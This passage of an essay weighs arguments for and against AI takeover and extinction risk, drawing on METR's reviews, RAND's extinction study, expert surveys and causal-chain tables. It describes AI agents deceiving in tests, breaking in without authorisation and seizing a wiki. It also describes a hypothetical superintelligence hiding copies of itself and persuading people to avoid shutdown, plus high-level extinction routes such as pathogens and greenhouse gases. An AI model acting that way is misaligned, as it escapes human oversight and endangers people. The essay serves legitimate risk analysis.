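METR found the rating more convincing than this reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

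The October review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's staff come largely from the AI safety side of this dispute, and Benton was about to join them. A sceptic may therefore discount their worries, but has less reason to discount their agreement that the risk was low.

If METR is right, people were safe from takeover in mid-2026 more because the first two premises did not yet hold than because the fifth did not. The systems could not yet do enough, for long enough, to take over. Raji and colleagues had also relied on limited capability in 2022, but this is less reassuring when capabilities are rising quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found a low risk of catastrophe from July's models, but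 also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Narayanan and Kapoor can't rely on limited capability either, since they expect AI to become more capable. They can answer that METR mainly reviewed one company's internal precautions, whereas many of the defences they recommend belong with the banks, hospitals and power companies that decide what an AI system may control. METR's review doesn't show whether those defences would work.

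## Human extinction: the arguments for rejecting it and the replies

Human extinction doesn't require an AI takeover, which could leave people alive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed both misuse and loss of control as paths to catastrophe. Only loss of control could lead to a takeover, so a critic who refutes a premise of the takeover argument still hasn't addressed the risk that someone uses AI to engineer a pandemic.

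An AI that would struggle to kill everyone might still be able to take over. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, makes this point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could later cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Dutch case supports this, since the occupiers went on to murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews. But an AI in control would still need some goal that led it to kill everyone.

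### Could anything kill everyone?

In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

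RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. It concludes that a nuclear war would be cataclysmic but that some people would probably survive. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

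Disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,000, it would have to kill about 99.9999 per cent. His team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The attacker would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves when they heard about the outbreak.

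Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can already make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the amount of plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

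An AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. He also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

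Marcus argued in 2025 that people were too resourceful and dispersed for AI to kill them all, and RAND's calculations for nuclear war support this. In 2026 he wrote that he had never seen a sophisticated attempt to explain how a machine would kill every last person, but the greenhouse-gas scenario is arguably one, and it came from sceptics. Its main obstacles are secrecy and control of the factories rather than physics.

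The Observatory objected that a machine much cleverer than RAND's researchers would not be limited to their three methods. A reader replied that the Observatory should then suggest a fourth. A list of known methods can't rule out an unknown one, but the possibility of an unknown method is poor evidence that one exists.

### What would have to happen first

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a realistic threat. They are AI researchers, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, so they aren't outsiders to the industry.

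Richards and colleagues noted that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. They argued that AI could do none of these by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and buildings, so a superintelligent system would presumably have a reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines alone could mine and ship the metals, make the chips and run the power stations. An AI could not hunt people unless it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate would depend on how many data centres people chose to build. Each of these developments would be a "checkpoint", a visible warning that people could act on.

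Richards and colleagues accepted that if a government built AI into an autonomous nuclear strike system, unexpected behaviour could kill millions of people. They thought a flawed AI was more likely to cause this than a brilliant one. They also allowed that extinction by a superintelligent AI was "not an impossibility", and denied only that it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

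To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives, they pointed out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three-quarters of all species. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks cleverer species naturally exterminate stupider ones. But the example is also awkward for them, because it shows that something with no goals can cause a mass extinction by changing the conditions other species live in.

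Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the checkpoints argument and two other common ones in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the paper sets out each argument premise by premise, so readers can check the reasoning. Swoboda and colleagues thought checkpoints would be of little use once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, talk people into helping it, hack into weapons and store copies of itself in many places in case someone tried to switch it off.

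Much of this follows from their definition of a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion, so it won't convince a critic who doubts that such a thing can exist. Their case about the earlier checkpoints is stronger because it depends on how people behave. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it and then agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Companies will also automate mines, ports and chip factories whenever it is profitable, and none of those decisions need look like a step towards extinction at the time.

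### The distraction argument

The most common argument against discussing extinction is that other AI risks should come first. The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), their response to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the day of its release. They accepted that progress in AI had perhaps raised the probability that a future system would wipe out humanity, but they thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any harm a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. They also objected that the industry leaders who signed the statement wanted rules that would strengthen their own position.

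Nature's editors made a similar complaint that June. In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues warned that other ethical questions are neglected when existential risk dominates the discussion. Richards and colleagues gave the fullest explanation of how this might happen. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another's worries. Rules can also conflict. A ban on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

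All this concerns attention. A person could accept every word of it and still believe that AI will probably kill everyone.

How much attention extinction should get depends partly on how soon it might happen. Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unpredictable breakthrough. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* still put present harms first, and said that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023. By late 2026 that was wrong, and researchers such as Coxon were warning of extinction within years. The case for dealing with present harms first is weaker if extinction could come soon. But Lazar and colleagues had also asked why anyone who believed that the next few systems might kill everyone didn't shut down the data centres, and the companies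 now find that harder to answer.

Richards and colleagues also claimed that giving priority to extinction may hamper work on known harms but "the converse is not true". If attention is finite, the converse must be true as well, since an official who spends a year on biased hiring software can't spend that year on extinction risk. They may have meant that work on present harms also reduces the later danger. This is true of some work, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but a test for racial bias would do little to stop an engineered plague.

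They also compared the worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. The comparison works against someone who multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss, but not against Marcus, who in 2025 put the chance at about 3 per cent. Three per cent of eight billion people is 240 million, which is alarming but finite, so a critic would have to dispute his estimate.

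### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

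The headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Whichever headlines people read, they thought these immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the May experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05). In the larger June experiment, the rating rose slightly, by an amount chance could easily explain. Together, the results suggest that reading five headlines doesn't make people care noticeably less about present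 harms.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstated what the experiments show when it concluded that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". A person can rate both dangers highly on these scales without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were the main concerns of Richards and colleagues. Five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of several years of news coverage.

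The evidence about institutions is thin. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found in 2023 that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of extinction spread. This counts against such talk having a large effect, but it can't show how much money or legislation critics would have won if nobody had mentioned extinction.

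Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### If the premises were true

Swoboda and colleagues mostly attack the critics' premises. Even if those premises were true, and talk of extinction did divert money and lawmaking from present harms, critics would have a good reason to want less of it, but that wouldn't be evidence that the danger is smaller.

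The checkpoints would show that people could prevent extinction, not that they will. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. Critics who complain that regulators give in to companies should be especially reluctant to rely on those regulators to prevent extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine what they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only through people's failings, such as greed, carelessness or belief in hype, so correcting these would deal with extinction too. The conclusion that takeover and superintelligence need little separate study follows from the premises, but one premise, that work on human failings makes such study unnecessary, is the point in dispute. If "failing" covers every careless decision, the argument applies to any technology and gives no guidance. If it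 means particular failings, someone has to study how extinction might happen to work out which of them could lead to it.

RAND's researchers could not establish their original hypothesis, that no method could kill everyone. This hypothesis is different because it is about the danger itself. If it were true, AI could not cause extinction, however badly people behaved.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

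Everyone discussed so far pictures an AI or its user causing extinction with a particular weapon or plan. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this kind of catastrophe "decisive" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses irrecoverably after an event it could once have survived. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that harm from existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

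Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, governments can't restore order or coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The cyberattack does so much damage because the earlier harms have removed the savings, trust and working institutions that would have limited it.

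Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent. RAND's estimate that a few thousand survivors could revive the species counts against extinction by this route. But her definition of existential risk doesn't require extinction, because it includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

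In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their priorities "roughly" matched her distinction, because they too wanted to move attention from a sudden takeover to gradual damage. But her scenario still depends heavily on hostile people such as cyberattackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism", in which companies and governments use AI to pursue their ordinary interests. They also think the damage, though extremely serious, is unlikely to be existential.

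Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario should still be easier for critics to accept than a takeover. It requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with a will of its own, and it starts from harms they already describe. Bender and Hanna's warning that machine-written text will pollute the supply of information could be an early part of it. But nobody has seen AI cause the kind of collapse the scenario ends in, and it has at least as many uncertain steps as the argument for takeover. A critic who rejects takeover as speculative therefore can't consistently accept all of Kasirzadeh's scenario on the same evidence.

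Bender, Hanna and Gebru do not appear to have adopted the view that harms matter mainly because they contribute to the fall of civilisation. They would have a reason to reject it, since on that view the six days Randal Quran Reid spent in jail would hardly count.

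## Whether evidence or causal mechanism explains where the line falls

Critics who reject the risk of extinction from AI usually say either that there is no evidence for it or that nobody has explained how it would happen. Critics who require evidence should accept a risk once cases of it appear, while those who require a causal mechanism should accept it once every step towards the harm is believable, even if the harm has never happened.

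### Risks that might be zero

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain speculative risk by comparing an asteroid with a war. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2 per cent reflected only uncertainty about its path, which further measurements resolved. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next decade is different, because the war depends on future events that better measurements won't reveal.

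They define a risk as speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. By this definition, the asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk and nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, because the argument for it rests on assumptions about AI systems that may be false and that researchers can investigate.

The definition sorts most AI risks roughly as the critics do. Mass surveillance isn't speculative, because governments already carry it out. Attacks on AI products aren't speculative either, because the weakness already exists. Autonomous weapons were arguably not speculative even in 2009, because they depended on what governments would decide to build, much as a nuclear war depends on what governments decide, and they could kill the wrong people however capable the software was. Takeover is speculative,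 because AI systems might never develop lasting goals of their own.

Biological weapons are a mixed case. People have carried out biological attacks without AI, so the risk of an attack is not zero, but AI may add nothing to that risk, and researchers can test whether it does. Critics disagree about this risk more than any other. Extinction is also a mixed case, because RAND's calculations suggest that AI could physically cause it, but nobody knows whether an AI would ever try.

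Even if the definition fits critics' positions, that doesn't show they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor published it after most critics had taken their positions. They had also used "speculative" more loosely in 2023, when they applied it to malicious disinformation, although people clearly do spread propaganda. Bender and Hanna don't treat AI takeover as an open question, so they can't be using the definition either.

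### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, argued that the category is incoherent, and that giving it low priority would be a mistake even if it were coherent. He pointed out that forecasters can't agree on nuclear war either. On Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters had disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of each catastrophe, nuclear or AI, at either 0 or 100 per cent, and for both, hidden facts could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon. Alexander admitted that the AI case was harder, but thought the difference was one of degree.

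The definition concerns what researchers could find out, so the point about what a god would know doesn't damage it. Researchers might discover that the risk of takeover was zero all along, but they won't discover that about nuclear war, because governments have nuclear weapons and one has used them. But Alexander is right that the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed in practice. Whether AI takes over depends partly on how trained systems behave, which is a matter of fact like the asteroid's path. It also depends partly on what companies and governments decide to do, just as the war depends on decisions.

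His stronger objection is in his appendix. Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of social trust among the serious risks, but nobody knows whether AI will weaken trust or strengthen it, and nobody has an exact model of the process. By their definition, this risk looks speculative too. They could answer that earlier technologies disrupted societies, and they do cite the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on precedent, which their definition doesn't mention.

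Alexander used Covid-19 as his example of the danger of waiting. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. One extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other thought that the world rarely changes so fast and that very bad outcomes were unlikely. Alexander accused people like the second group of acting as if uncertainty about the danger meant they were certainly safe. He also mentioned the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. Covid is an imperfect comparison, because there had been many earlier pandemics but there has never been an AI takeover.

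Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to speculative risks by paying for research, monitoring how people use AI and encouraging researchers who disagree to run studies together. They don't tell governments to ignore these risks, and Alexander acknowledged that he was inferring that they did. Astronomers responded in much the same way to a 2 per cent risk of an asteroid strike, by observing the asteroid more closely. But an asteroid's path becomes clearer over time, whereas the clearest evidence of an AI takeover might not appear until it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk "it may be too late".

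They also expect the two camps' differences to be "unlikely to be empirically resolved", which is hard to reconcile with defining a speculative risk as one that research could resolve. If they are right about the camps, officials will have to act while the question is still open. The two sides agree more about what to do in the meantime than their essays' titles suggest. Both want transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

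### The case against probability estimates

In the earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, thought such comparisons did make a non-speculative case for concern. The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending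 on how one combined and interpreted the comparisons. The top of that range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view more than the paper's conclusion.

Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of huge asteroid impacts that nobody has seen. They extrapolate the frequency of these impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a machine.

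That leaves personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave a median of 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a further attempt at persuasion, with 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent.

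Such figures vary partly because people mean different things by "doom". Axios notes that some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

A forecaster's track record can't settle who is right either, because exaggerating the probability of very rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

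They suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately left out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their figures.

This is a convincing case against treating 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent as a measurement, but it also casts doubt on their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know that if the uncertainty applies in both directions.

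Narayanan and Kapoor also advised anyone who did use estimates of extinction risk to trust forecasting experts over AI experts. Later results weaken that advice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's short-range predictions and found that language models had scored far higher than expected on three well-known tests. Superforecasters had given those results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, and experts had given them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Predicting a test score is much easier than predicting extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend forecasting milestones of this sort.

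Narayanan has put that recommendation into practice. He co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a panel of 339 experts who make regular predictions about AI. In May and June 2026 the organisers also asked panel members about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. These figures are still guesses, but they suggest that part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, which people can observe.

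### What AI researchers worry about

Surveys can show whether people who work on AI draw the line where the critics do, though they can't measure the true risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. About 15 per cent of the researchers they contacted took part, or 2,778 people. The survey asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent), dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses (73 per cent), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73 per cent) and worsening inequality (71 per cent).

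Answers about extinction depended on the wording of the question. When Grace's team asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked other participants about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent. An outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so at least one median is wrong.

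Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it didn't specify "by which mechanism" AI would cause extinction. Grace replied in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that there should be at least one survey of whether researchers consider the risk a concern.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid suggesting probabilities to respondents. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers, asking an open-ended question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. O’Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology.

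That goes a little beyond the evidence. Someone who worries most about malicious use may also think extinction fairly likely, perhaps from an engineered plague. Asking researchers whether they agree with specific statements gives a different impression. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence, a machine about as versatile as a person, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

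The most detailed recent comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). In late 2025 they asked 272 experts how likely 24 risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Each expert rated the risks within their expertise, saw the other experts' reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparably vast harm to society.

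| Survey | What the figures mean | False information | Malicious use or weapons | Concentrated or authoritarian power | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 (1,345 researchers) | Share choosing substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 73% | 73% | Outside the top five |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 (3,718 answers) | Share naming it as their greatest worry | 8.8% | 10.6% | 3.9% | 4.0%, plus 3.4% for existential risk |
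| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 (272 experts) | Average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 12.8% | 21.0% | 18.0% | About 17% |

The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Researchers in all three surveys ranked misuse by people above machines that escape control, as the critics do. But the experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted ranked misalignment only slightly below concentrated power and above false information, so they did not treat it as fiction. However, the threshold was low enough that a misaligned trading program could meet it by losing $100 billion without threatening anyone's life.

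### Did the evidence come first?

If critics accepted risks only on evidence, cases of each harm should have appeared before the critics warned about it. The table compares prominent public statements with the evidence available when they were made and in late 2026. Some critics may have raised a risk earlier than the statement listed.

| Risk | Critics' position and date | Evidence then | Evidence in late 2026 |
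|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Accepted by Noel Sharkey and colleagues, 2009 | Guns that shot down missiles and drones that attacked radars, but no known case of a machine choosing a person to kill | A few reported attacks on people, and wide use of software that recommends targets |
| Mass surveillance | Accepted by Buolamwini, and by Bender and Hanna, 2023 | Wrongful arrests, Clearview's database, police software in Xinjiang | More of the same, but no public proof that a government reads everyone's messages |
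| Attacks on AI products | Accepted by Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023 | Chatbots that revealed confidential details | A demonstration in which a coding agent ran an attacker's code |
| Biological misuse | Accepted by Marcus and called hypothetical by Khlaaf and colleagues, 2024 | Small trials that found no significant help from AI | Large gains on computer tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory, no known attack |
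| AI-assisted hacking | Anthropic's claims doubted by Khlaaf and Bender, April 2026 | Anthropic's own tests, then a British government test | Official reports of a marked rise in attacks, mostly through known weaknesses |
| Takeover | Called premature by Raji and colleagues, 2022, and rejected by Gebru and colleagues, 2023 | Thought experiments and game programs that chased the wrong score | Deception in tests and unauthorised break-ins by AI agents, but no known attempt to seize lasting power |
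| Extinction | Rejected by Bender and Hanna, 2023 | Argument | Argument, plus RAND's calculations |

The evidence explanation fits surveillance and attacks on AI products well, but it doesn't fit autonomous weapons, which Sharkey and his colleagues began campaigning against eleven years before the first suspected autonomous attack on people. The 2021 warning about extremist message boards didn't rest on a known case either, so evidence of the harm itself can't have been the critics' only criterion.

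Biological misuse is also a problem for the evidence explanation. In 2024, Marcus and Khlaaf had much the same null results available, but Marcus was alarmed while Khlaaf and her colleagues considered the subject a distraction. They differed over how much evidence a person should need before worrying about a rare but enormous harm.

The evidence on takeover has also changed a good deal, as companies have begun to report break-ins by their own AI agents, but Gebru, Bender and Hanna have kept the same view of existential risk. They may be right that these incidents are too minor to matter, but if so, they need to say what kind of incident would matter.

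The evidence explanation could still hold if evidence for the parts of a forecast counts as well as evidence for the whole. Sharkey had never seen a robot choose a victim, but he knew that the components existed. However, judging a forecast by its parts means judging its causal mechanism.

### The causal chains compared

In the next table, "observed" means a link has occurred outside a test, "tested" means researchers have demonstrated it under controlled conditions, and "argued" means only reasoning supports it.

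| Chain | Link | Status in late 2026 | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | An army wants weapons that don't need a radio link | Observed | Jamming in Ukraine |
| Autonomous weapon | Software recognises a target | Observed | Drones that fly their own final approach |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon attacks people without anyone approving the target | Observed, in a few reported cases | Attacks described by the Ukrainian company Saker |
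| Autonomous weapon | It kills the wrong person | Observed with a supervised weapon, argued for a fully autonomous one | The British jet shot down by a Patriot battery in 2003 |
| Biological attack | Someone wants to kill strangers with a disease | Observed | The anthrax letters of 2001 |
| Biological attack | A model gives that person better information | Tested | Novices who were about four times as accurate with models |
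| Biological attack | The model helps that person make the agent | Argued | No clear effect in the largest laboratory trial |
| Biological attack | The release kills very large numbers | Argued | The anthrax letters killed five people |
| Takeover | AI becomes broadly more capable than people | Tested for some tasks, argued in general | METR's software tasks |
| Takeover | It pursues a goal for a long time | Tested for long tasks, argued for months or years | The same tests |
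| Takeover | Its goal differs from what people want | Tested in small cases, argued for a lasting goal | The boat-racing program |
| Takeover | It gathers power to achieve the goal | Argued, apart from minor cases | Agents that took over an old wiki |
| Takeover | People fail to notice or stop it | Observed for slow detection, argued for failure to stop it | The break-in that Anthropic found after about seven months |

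The more certain a risk's causal chain is, the more widely these critics accept the risk. Most of the weapons chain has already happened. Two important links in the biological chain rest on argument, and critics are divided about it. In the strong form that the conclusion needs, every link in the takeover chain rests on argument alone, and almost all of these critics reject it for now. Causal mechanism therefore explains where the line falls better than evidence of the harm does.

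Concerns about evidence and causal mechanism explain where some critics draw the line better than where others do. Narayanan, Kapoor, Melanie Mitchell and Marcus object to particular steps in the arguments for these risks, and new evidence about those steps could answer them. Bender and Gebru also question the motives behind the warnings.

The causal chain for weapons also looked much weaker in 2009. Machines had attacked missiles and radars, but a sceptic could have said that only argument supported the more important claim that they would attack people. People who worry about AI takeover are in much the same position now. A critic can fairly answer that the gap between attacking a radar and attacking a person in a crowd was smaller than the gap between an agent misusing a wiki and one seizing power over a country. Armies were also paying engineers to close the first gap. But AI companies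 are now paying engineers to make agents more capable and independent, which would close part of the second gap.

### Multiplying and adding

Even people who agree about every link can reach very different totals. Suppose that a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong in turn, and that each has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. Suppose also that there are ten such routes to catastrophe. **All the figures in this example are invented.**

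| Invented case | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| Ten routes with nothing in common | 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰ | 27% |
| Ten routes that share their first four links | 0.5⁴ × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) | 6.2% |

A route leads to disaster only if every link in it holds, so the probabilities of the links multiply and the chance of any one route is small. Any one route is enough to cause disaster, so the probabilities of separate routes roughly add. Adding them for the ten separate routes gives 31 per cent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where more than one route leads to disaster. If all ten routes begin with the same four links, a failure at any of those links blocks them all, so having ten routes raises the chance of disaster much less.

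Sceptics prefer to take one story, such as the paperclip maximiser, and multiply the probabilities of its steps. Bates multiplied along a chain of steps in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but warned that an average can mislead when the uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude. A sceptic can also make any story look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, giving each a probability below one and ignoring how much the earlier steps raise the probability of the later ones.

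People who fear catastrophe prefer to add up the possible routes to it. If a critic refutes one, they can offer another, such as a plague, a cyberattack or a route nobody has thought of. This is legitimate when the routes are separate, but takeover scenarios usually assume that AI becomes far more capable than people, so their likelihoods largely depend on whether that happens. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up their own results in this way. If each of their 24 risks had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 per cent. They did not estimate a combined figure, and they thought the outcomes were probably correlated.

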